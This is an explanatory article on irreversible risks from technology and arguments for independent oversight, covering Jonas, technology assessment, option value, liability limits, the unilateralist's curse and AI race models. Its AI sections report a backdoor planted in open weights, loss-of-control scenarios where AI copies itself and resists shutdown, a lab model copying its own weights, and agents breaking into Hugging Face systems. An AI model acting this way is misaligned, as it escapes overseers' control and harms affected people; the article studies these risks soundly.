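# Irreversible risks from scientific and technological progress without independent oversight

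## What is the argument that progress needs independent oversight?

Some products of science and technology cause irreversible changes, which here means changes that people cannot undo at all, or could undo only at a cost or over a time that makes the attempt unrealistic. An insecticide that farmers spray on one continent can reach the Antarctic, and later generations may inherit the changes a doctor makes to an embryo's genes. The people who develop such technologies usually also judge whether they are safe. Since the late 1960s, a number of philosophers, scientists and lawyers have argued that somebody else should judge as well.

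Independent oversight is the usual name for that outside judgement. A body examines an activity, with some power to report on it or stop it, and the people who carry out the activity do not appoint, pay or direct that body. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some technologies can change human life irreversibly.
2. Developers who answer only to themselves take more of this risk than society would accept.
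3. Learning from mistakes fails when nobody can undo the mistake.
4. An independent and impartial body would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Therefore such bodies should exist before the technology spreads.

The premise about mistakes explains the word "before" in the conclusion. Early steam boilers burst, engineers studied the wreckage, and later boilers were safer. If every technology worked that way, developers who took too much risk would cause harm, but courts, insurers and better engineering could deal with it afterwards. The argument applies only where mistakes can't be corrected in this way. It is therefore narrower than the claim that "technology needs regulation", and somebody can accept it for engineered pathogens while rejecting it for kitchen appliances.

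### Where the argument comes from

Much of the moral reasoning comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*. Older moral rules, such as love of one's neighbour, concern people who are alive at the same time, and acts whose good or harm soon appears close by. Jonas thought modern technology had ended both conditions. Its effects reach across the planet and into later centuries, they are irreversible, and they accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation nobody has met before and "for which the lessons of experience are powerless". People can also do more than they can foresee the results of. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the final consequences is itself a reason for restraint, and he proposed the rule that the effects of action must remain "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to public policy rather than to individuals,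 whose conduct seldom has effects on that scale.

Jonas returned to the rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He recommended a "heuristics of fear", which means picturing a possible loss to find out what is worth protecting. He also forbade anyone to gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). This prohibition gives no guidance when holding back is also a gamble, as it would be if a risky technology were the best defence against a plague. The 1972 lecture did not propose a design for an institution. In it, Jonas asked what force could represent the future in the present, but admitted that he was stuck on the prior question of which values it should apply.

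By then Representative Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, had asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study of technology assessment, meaning the examination of a technology's wider effects early enough for decision-makers to use the results. Harvey Brooks of Harvard chaired the panel that wrote the Academy's *Technology* (1969). The panel planned to study past failures and ask how people could have done better, but gave this up because technologies differ so much that no manageable set of cases looked representative. Anyone who argues from famous disasters still has this difficulty. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give its members early notice of a technology's good and bad effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

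*Anticipation under the human right to science* (Besson, 2023) argues that states have legal duties to anticipate the harms of science. It bases these duties on Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty. The article gives everyone a right to the benefits of scientific progress, and Besson reads it as also protecting people from the harms of science. On this reading, a state must take precautions against a serious and irreversible harm while it is still uncertain, and must act to prevent it once scientists are certain of it. A state breaches these duties only if it knew or should have known of the risk, could have acted, and unreasonably failed to do so. The same right obliges states to promote useful science, so they cannot meet their duties by banning all science.

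Besson also points out that international lawyers usually rely on current scientific knowledge to settle how certain a harm is, so scientists end up judging their own field when the harm would come from science itself. Besson would not leave the responsibility to public authorities alone, and still less to scientists alone, and regrets that hardly any international institutions exist to share it. In its General Comment No. 25 (2020), the United Nations committee that interprets the treaty took up the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm justifies protective action before the harm is proved. The harms the committee lists as unacceptable include those that are "serious and effectively irreversible". For controversial cases, the committee wants informed public deliberation on whether to accept the risk, which means experts of any kind would not make the final decision.

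### What kind of evidence each premise needs

Natural scientists have to determine, one technology at a time, whether a technology can change human life irreversibly. They ask, for example, how long a compound persists or whether an altered organism can breed in the wild. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and the Academy's panel observed that pollution is harder to reverse in a lake than in a river. The panel wanted decision-makers to count the loss of future options as a cost alongside the others, though it had no method for quantifying that loss.

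The premise about developers draws on economics and the study of behaviour. The panel described how a chemical plant that ignores pollution has lower costs than one that treats its waste, and so prospers at the expense of its more responsible competitor. Case histories and experiments can show how often people behave this way. But the premise also involves a comparison with what society would accept, and the panel warned, in its discussion of the general welfare, that there is no "agreed-upon algebra" for setting one group's losses against another's gains. Surveys and votes help a little, but a developer can always reply that the public would accept the risk if it understood the benefits, and sometimes that will be true.

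The claim that learning fails rests partly on logic and partly on the speed at which products spread. According to the panel, Americans had barely 100,000 television sets in use in 1948, a million the next year and 50 million a decade later. At that rate of growth, a harm that takes ten years to appear will emerge after almost everyone has bought the product, when makers and buyers both have a stake in carrying on. Later writers call this problem the Collingridge dilemma. An opponent can answer that people learn from laboratory work, limited trials, near misses and other small mistakes before they make large ones. The panel itself believed that careful experiments in the early days of certain pesticides might have changed the course of pest control. The premise is therefore strong for harms that emerge only at full scale or after a long delay, and weak for the rest.

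Most of the disagreement is over whether an overseer would do better, and by enough to justify its drawbacks. Testing this would require comparing similar technologies with and without an overseer, and such comparisons are rarely available. The panel expected better assessment to change the quality of innovation but leave its quantity much the same. It offered no data for this, and one member, Morris Tanenbaum of the manufacturer Western Electric, did not fully agree. The panel also conceded that people foresee difficulties more easily than the inventions that will overcome them, and that interested parties in construction and transport had used warnings of danger to suppress competing technologies.

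### Advice, audit, inspection and licensing

Some overseers have much more power than others. An advisory body studies a technology and makes recommendations that nobody has to follow. An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard and reports a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. An inspector has a legal right to enter and look, even if the developer objects. A licensing body has the most power, because the activity is illegal until it gives approval. By 1969 Congress had chosen this last approach for drugs and nuclear reactors, whose makers had to persuade an agency in advance that certain hazards fell within set limits.

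Audit is the form of independent oversight that appears most often in current proposals for artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, and evaluators are organisations that test those models or examine the developers' safety practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should have deep access to confidential information, because developers can now influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluations. How much outsiders may see became a central dispute in 2026.

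The Academy's panel wanted a new body "to study and to recommend but not to act", and emphatically rejected any single agency with power to permit or forbid new technologies in general. Its members doubted that such an agency could withstand the political pressure it would attract. They also held that a choice between technologies is a choice between people's interests, which belongs to elected bodies and to regulators with narrow mandates. And they thought that the new body would lose its reputation for impartiality if it had a power of approval. They acknowledged a drawback, which they called something of a paradox, that a body without power still needs influence and so has to be close to the President and Congress.

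The Office of Technology Assessment had that closeness, but Congress ended its funding in 1995, as the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) records. Senate Republicans had wanted to cut spending and argued that another congressional service could take over many of its duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. An advisory office is easier to remove than a licensing agency, because legislators need only cut its budget rather than rewrite the law on what companies may sell.

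In *A Dangerous Master* (2015), reviewed in Issues in Science and Technology (2016), Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach proposes keeping government enforcement alongside industry standards and codes of conduct. He would add a coordinating committee to look for gaps and conflicts among the bodies already working in an emerging field. The committee would depend on the standing of its members, "accomplished elders" whose qualifications he does not specify.

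### Independent is not the same as impartial

Independence concerns a body's ties to the people it oversees, while impartiality means having no stake in the outcome and no prior commitment to either side. A company's own safety scientist may be impartial without being independent, but outsiders have no good way to know. A body can also be independent but partial, which is easier to miss.

In the 1960s the United States government backed a supersonic airliner. The Federal Aviation Agency did not work for any aircraft maker, but it was responsible for promoting the aircraft, and the panel doubted that it could be fully trusted to judge the sonic boom objectively. The panel added that a government might, rightly or wrongly, consider such a project critical in a contest with other nations. Officials who want their country to win such a contest can accept a risk that no company has paid them to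 overlook, and rules about fees and appointments would not address this.

Overseers can also be biased against a technology. The panel thought that some regulators develop "a dangerous bias against innovation" because they have a duty to prevent hazards but none to secure benefits, so it wanted assessors with neither a technology to promote nor a hazard to control. It did not expect to find people without opinions, and it recommended opening the new body to as many competing influences as possible, with spokesmen for interests too weak or scattered to organise. On this view, a body's impartiality depends more on the arguments it has to hear than on the character of its members, so an overseer who works in secret would struggle to qualify as impartial.

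### The checks that remain without an independent overseer

Progress without independent oversight is usually still subject to other checks. Developers and scientists can regulate themselves by setting and enforcing their own rules. They know the technology best, and Besson would encourage more self-regulation inside a public legal framework. Customers can refuse to buy. Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it does, and that prospect alone may change its conduct. The panel cited carmakers' withdrawal of defective cars as a response to public opinion and the threat of regulation or lawsuits.

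The panel considered these checks important. It opposed requiring every producer to prove every new product harmless, because useful technologies would go unused while officials deliberated. Wherever possible, it preferred to give developers a reason to reduce harm themselves.

These checks fail in identifiable cases. Prices leave out costs to people outside the sale. The panel noted that lawsuits work badly when many sources contribute to one harm over years, as in air pollution, or when a great many people each suffer a little, as under the flight path of a supersonic aircraft. A court can award money for an irreversible loss, but it cannot make the defendant restore what was lost. Lawsuits also need a plaintiff, and Jonas observed that by the time the unborn can complain, the culprits will be gone.

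An independent overseer is not automatically more accountable to the people who will live with the results of new technology. Jonas criticized representative government itself, because its public agencies answer only to present interests. A body that such a government appoints and funds may be independent of every company it examines and still answer to no one who represents those future people.

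## What makes a technological change irreversible?

The argument for independent oversight begins with the premise that some technologies can change human life irreversibly. People who worry about irreversible change want to know whether anyone could restore a particular earlier state, such as the forest that stood where a highway now runs. In a broader sense, everything people do is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a couple who holiday in Greece one July and can never spend that July any other way. Likewise, a government can tear down a highway, but the land will still have spent those years under tarmac. This sense is too broad to distinguish one change from another.

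### Impossible, too costly or too slow

A change can be irreversible because undoing it is physically impossible, as when a patient dies, because undoing it would cost more than anybody will pay, or because recovery would take too long to help anyone now alive. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is why Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks climate change threatens to be irreversible for all practical purposes. Better techniques can lower a cost or shorten a delay, but they can't reverse a death. Since irreversibility comes in degrees, Sunstein thinks the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect. Anyone who calls a technology irreversible should therefore be able to name the obstacle, because a critic can rebut a claim based on cost by finding a cheaper method.

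Partial remedies, such as the money a court awards after a death, make it harder to say which losses are irreversible. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if the available remedies are inadequate.

Whether a change is irreversible is separate from how severe it is. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein points out, but few people take precautions against it. A financial crash can ruin millions of people and be largely over within ten years. An irreversible change is also a risk only if it is for the worse, and doctors wanted the eradication of smallpox to be permanent. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. A harm that lasts longer does more damage in total, but a developer can be right that a product's effects are mild and still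 wrong that somebody could reverse them.

### Species, genes, knowledge and railways

Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible change. In nineteenth-century North America, hunters learned by telegraph where passenger pigeons were nesting and sent the meat to cities by rail. The last known bird died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Geneticists might one day build a similar bird from museum specimens and a living relative, but that would not restore the original population. Sunstein thinks people who mourn a species often mean that they have lost something unique, which no sum of money could match in kind. On this view, a species need not be infinitely valuable, but money is the wrong scale for measuring its value.

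Organisms that spread by themselves are hard to stop because, unlike a pesticide that farmers must keep spraying, they need no further help from the people who released them. In 1935 agricultural scientists released cane toads in Queensland, Australia, to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads made little difference to the beetles and went on to colonise much of northern Australia, where they poison the native animals that eat them. People do sometimes eradicate a self-spreading organism, as they did smallpox, but in that case they had a very good vaccine and the virus had no animal host.

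Heritable genome edits are changes to the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg that a person can pass on to children. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui made such edits to embryos before the births of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Nobody can remove an edit from every cell of a grown person, but carriers could avoid passing it on, because clinics can already test embryos for a known genetic change and choose those without it. Ending the inheritance this way would require every carrier to know about the edit, want to end it and be able to afford the treatment. An edit that is permanent in a person could therefore still be removed from the population, at least until there are too many carriers to trace.

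Knowledge outlasts the objects that people make with it. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, but its engineers still knew how to make a bomb. Skills do fade when nobody practises them. In the 2000s American weapons makers had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret warhead material, because they had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. They succeeded, helped by knowing that it was possible. Reversing a discovery would require everyone who knows it to forget it, and no one could be allowed to make it again.

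Infrastructure can be just as lasting, although nothing physical prevents people from changing it. In the 1840s Spanish engineers chose a wider railway track than most of Europe was adopting. Spain has built its high-speed lines to the standard width since the 1990s, but most of its older network still has the wide track because conversion is expensive and disrupts traffic. Power can become entrenched in a similar way, but the people who hold it will also fight to keep it. If every hospital in a country depended on one company's software, that company would have the money and leverage to resist a law to break it up.

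### Ozone loss was severe but is slowly reversing

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans, are a hard test for the definition. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields the ground from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, and nobody had a practical way to remove them, so an observer at the time could reasonably have called the loss irreversible.

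The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone, which builds up again as the chlorine declines. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. In 2022, scientists assessing the ozone layer for the United Nations expected it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Because the attempt to repair the layer was realistic, the damage counts under the definition as severe and slowly reversible. The recovery will not undo the skin cancers that people developed in the meantime.

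The outcome depended on industry and politics as well as chemistry. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. If thousands of small workshops had made the gases and no substitute had existed, the atmosphere might have gone on losing ozone for generations. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising again despite a treaty banning it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. To judge in advance whether a harm is reversible, an overseer must therefore predict how well people will cooperate to reverse it.

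### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

An overseer who can't yet tell whether a technology is good can ask whether anyone needs to decide now. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) gave economists a way to answer, using the example of officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a virgin redwood forest. Clearing the forest would be permanent, but if the officials wait, they may learn more about its value and can still permit logging later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of logging now should be reduced to reflect the options that logging destroys.

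The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose people could use a technology for two periods. With probability 0.7 it is good and brings a gain of 10 in each period of use. Otherwise it is bad and brings a loss of 20 in each period of use. Nobody knows which it is until the end of the first period, when everyone finds out, even if they have not used it.

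| Choice | If good (0.7) | If bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, with no way to withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | −20 − 20 = −40 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 |
| Wait, then start only if good | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Start now, and withdraw if bad | 10 + 10 = 20 | −20 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 |

If people can withdraw the technology, they should start now, because starting now has an expected value of 8 and waiting has an expected value of 7. If they can't, they should wait, because the expected value of starting now falls to 2. The gains, costs and probabilities are the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone changes the decision. The calculation uses plain averages, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion. If the technology can't be withdrawn, a developer who compared starting now only with never starting would go ahead, because 2 is more than 0.

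The quasi-option value in this example is 6. If the delay produced no new information, the expected gain in period two would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. With the information, it is 7. Waiting is better than starting now by only 5, because it gives up one period in which the technology was worth 1 on average. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck call this net figure option value, which is easy to confuse with quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, works out the exact relation between the two.

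The example can also show how sure a developer ought to be. Starting now instead of waiting gains one extra period of use, worth 10 if the technology is good. The price is the harm that occurs before anyone can end it if the technology is bad. Let p be the probability that it is good, and let m be the number of periods for which the harm would last. Starting now is better when

10p > 20m(1 − p), which means p > 2m / (2m + 1).

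If people can end the harm after one period, they need to be more than 67% sure it won't happen. The threshold is 80% for a harm that lasts two periods and about 95% for ten. These figures leave out discounting, which gives later gains and losses less weight. The threshold doesn't jump when a harm becomes "irreversible", and a very slow recovery calls for nearly as much caution as no recovery. The threshold never reaches 100% for a harm of finite length, so irreversibility by itself doesn't justify a ban.

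Fisher later set out three conditions for the extra value, which Sunstein quotes: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect that this uncertainty will shrink over time, and an irreversible alternative. The result doesn't hold without the prospect of learning. Suppose people can learn what the technology is like only by using it. Waiting is then worth 1 and starting now is worth 2, so starting now is better even though nobody can withdraw.

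A small trial may still make caution worthwhile. If a trial at a tenth of full scale were enough to reveal the truth, it would be worth 0.7 × (1 + 10) − 0.3 × (2 + 2) = 6.5, even if nobody could withdraw it. This works only if the trial stays small. A small release can spread, as cane toads did in Australia from about a hundred imported animals.

The result can also fail when waiting causes a permanent loss, such as the deaths of patients whom a new medicine would have saved. In the example, it would be better to start at once if that loss were greater than 5.

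### Published AI weights cannot be recalled

Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible, and developers have already done it many times. Weights are the numerical values that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers instead keep the weights private and sell access through an online service. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can withdraw all the copies. Websites that host the files can delete them, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere.

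Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer correct a fault for every user at once, as it could with a private model. It can only offer a new version and hope that people switch to it. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further on their own examples. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA have warned businesses that developers can no longer enforce safeguards on every copy. It also describes an experiment in which researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a hidden, lasting behaviour in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. The developer thus loses control over both who has the original and what later versions do. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts this loss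 of control but argues that governments can still reduce the risks by applying export controls at the right points.

Not every irreversible release is harmful. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, and then published it. That release is permanent, but GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recalled in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). Published weights also let outside researchers look for flaws, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and let people adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous, though they add that this depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

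For stronger models, the developer has to judge the danger before publication, including the danger of versions that other people have not yet made. A common approach is to ask how much risk a release adds to what is already available. Nobody can take back earlier releases, so each becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved. Some protections also work best when applied early. Removing harmful material from the training data can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

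A thief who copied a private model's weights could distribute them as permanently as a developer who published them, and perhaps without any of the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### Would a loss of control over AI be irreversible?

The claim that people could permanently lose control of AI systems is supported much more by argument than by observation. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the argument in a 2023 paper signed by 24 researchers. Nobody knew how to make AI behaviour reliably match complex human values, they wrote, so even well-meaning developers might build systems with unintended goals. A capable enough system could then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do. If it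 did this skilfully, people might no longer be able to intervene. The paper also described a slower route, in which companies and armies that kept humans checking every AI decision might lose to rivals that did not, until AI systems held critical roles that nobody could easily take back.

The comparison with worms also supports a calmer conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already drawn the general lesson that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. The comparison is less reassuring if future AI systems would plan ahead to defeat the people removing them, which worms don't do. Whether they would is disputed.

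Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Any event that fits this definition is irreversible or close to it, so the open question is whether such an event will occur. The response framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is based on the difference between the costly and impossible cases. Governments can prepare to regain control when doing so would be extremely costly, but only prevention can help when it would be impossible.

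Some experts think AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to escape human control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to bring about a loss of control, although the length of the tasks they could manage had been doubling about every seven months. Whether a loss of control would be permanent depends most on whether a system could keep running when people tried to shut it down. The models that testers examined could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks to rent cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it had been led to believe were its own weights to new servers.

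In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave the 2023 argument a partial test outside the laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the United Nations General Assembly, examined the incident. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. Because people stopped the agents, the incident is evidence for the early steps of the argument but not for the claim that control, once lost, stays lost. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable systems could be stopped. These assessments are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio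 led the 2023 paper, chairs the international report and co-chairs the panel.

Whether AI could make a concentration of power last is also untested, because no government has yet relied on it heavily enough to show. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could cement global inequality and enable pervasive surveillance. Past concentrations of power have ended, often because soldiers, officials or workers stopped cooperating. Those who expect an AI-backed regime to last longer argue that machines could replace many of these people and would not refuse orders. A sceptic can reply that such a regime would still have rivals, and would depend on machines that might fail or be seized by an opponent.

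## Why would people who mean no harm take irreversible risks?

The scientists who released cane toads in Australia wanted to save a sugar crop, and the chemists who developed CFCs wanted a refrigerant that did not poison people. The argument for oversight assumes that developers like these, if they answer only to themselves, take more risk than society would accept. Four mechanisms could make that true without malice: external costs, the limits of liability, the unilateralist's curse and races between competitors. The unilateralist's curse depends on somebody misjudging the facts, but in the other three cases a developer can estimate the danger correctly and still go ahead.

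### Developers keep the gains and share out the harm

An external cost is a harm to people who have no part in the decision that causes it. Suppose a company can earn $1 billion from a product that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage around the world. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the world is better off without the product unless its users gain more than $4 billion from it. But if the company's owners would suffer only a thousandth of the damage, their expected loss is $5 million, so they will launch it.

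The same thing happens when many people each do a little harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines an action that saves each person a small fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity, judging by how little most people give to global charity. He adds that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good, in which case the saving would have to be larger.

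A global catastrophe would harm developers too, and somebody who expected a 10% chance of killing their own family would presumably stop. The fact that most of the harm would fall on others matters more when the probability is small. Mountaineers and test pilots knowingly accept a small chance of death for something they value, but a developer who accepts similar odds of a global disaster accepts them for eight billion other people too.

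Innovation also has external benefits. A company that sells a vaccine earns nothing from the people who stay well because their neighbours took it, so it may invest too little. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that AI models can benefit people who never pay for them, but that the market supplies too little safety because everyone benefits from safety whether or not they pay for it. External costs therefore lead to too much risk only where they outweigh the external benefits.

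### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

In principle, courts can correct for external costs by making a company pay for all the harm it does, so that it weighs that harm as its own. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because they would lose $30,000 either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

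The limit also makes the company less careful once the plant is running. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and a $5 million safety system would cut its chance from 2% to 1%. The system saves the public $100 million on average, which is 1% of $10 billion. It saves the company only $1 million, which is 1% of the $100 million it could lose, so the company does not buy it. The company would make the same choice if the damage were $10 trillion.

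The liability rule also affects how much care a firm takes. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell proved that firms start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence, because proper care then frees them from liability. In the example, the company would buy the safety system only if it owned more than $500 million under strict liability, or more than $250 million under negligence. But a court can apply a negligence rule only if it can say what proper care would have been, and with a new technology there may be no accepted answer.

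Firms that could cause more damage than they can pay for also have a reason not to buy liability insurance. If a firm with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

In the extreme case, human extinction, no court would be left to award damages, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to avoid it. For smaller disasters, how well lawsuits deter a developer depends on its size. A start-up that engineers microbes could easily cause more harm than it could pay for, but a company worth a trillion dollars could pay for almost any accident on record. Directors may also fear prison or disgrace, whatever the firm's assets.

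### The most optimistic actor decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, where he thought they would provide some hunting and "a touch of home". The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse, in which several actors can each take a step alone, so the one who most overestimates its value decides for everybody.

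In their model, every actor wants what is best for all. A step has a true value, and each actor estimates that value with a random error. Suppose the step is harmful, and let p be the chance that one actor's error is large enough to make it look good. With N actors who judge independently, the chance that at least one of them takes the step is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly judging this to be good, the chance that at least one would do it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It would be 23% with five countries and 92% with 50. This is true even though no country in the example is selfish and their estimates aren't too optimistic on average. As the group grows, the average of many independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further above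 it. The other countries lose time and money if they can reverse the first mistake, but if they can't, it is permanent.

The chance that a harmful step goes ahead depends heavily on whether the actors' errors are independent and on how many actors must agree. The table gives this chance when each of 20 actors has a 5% chance of misjudging the step.

| Who must agree | All 20 judge independently | Four groups of five, each sharing one analysis | All 20 share one analysis |
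|---|---|---|---|
| Any one actor | 64% | 19% | 5% |
| Any two actors | 26% | 19% | 5% |
| A majority (11 or more) | about 1 in 2 billion | about 1 in 2,000 | 5% |

Shared errors weaken the curse because they leave fewer separate chances for somebody to be wrong, but they also remove most of the benefit of a vote. If all 20 countries rely on the same flawed climate model, a majority vote is no safer than one country's decision. Experts in one field usually share training, data and methods, so the middle column is probably more realistic than the first.

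Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by sharing information, deferring to a vote or demanding stronger evidence. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that rational actors would do some of this unprompted. Each would realise that their choice matters only if everybody else holds back, and that others holding back suggests acting may be a mistake. But if everyone always held back for this reason, nobody could learn anything from others holding back, so the stable result is that each acts only some of the time.

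The essay considers 15 scientists who each have an independent impression, right 75% of the time, of whether publishing a paper would do good. If everyone with a favourable impression published, the chance that a harmful paper came out would be about 99%. Rational scientists with a favourable impression would publish only about 15% of the time, which lowers that chance to about 43% but leaves an 18% chance that nobody publishes a good paper. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time whether the paper was good or harmful, so the scientists would do much better by talking to each other than by relying on rational caution alone.

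In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters where no such later stage exists, which is most likely with rare extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies.

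Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites examples including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. But a hospital that tried handwashing and found it useless could have stopped the next day. Cases like this are good evidence for letting people take reversible steps on their own, but much weaker evidence for letting them release a self-spreading organism.

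The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a step. If 20 reviewers can each veto a good project, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, it will be blocked 64% of the time. Giving every interested body a veto would therefore prevent some harmful steps but also block too many good ones.

### Racing teams can cut safety knowingly

Competition can push careful people into risks they would all prefer to avoid. Bostrom imagines a version of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, in which calculations showed a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Resolving the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would build one first.

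*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this kind of situation, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

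Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens when

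s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this figure is more than 1.

When μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five teams run a 60% risk. A larger μ also lowers the risk.

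Information about the teams' skills increases the risk. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skills. An overseer who published each company's progress could therefore make this kind of race more dangerous.

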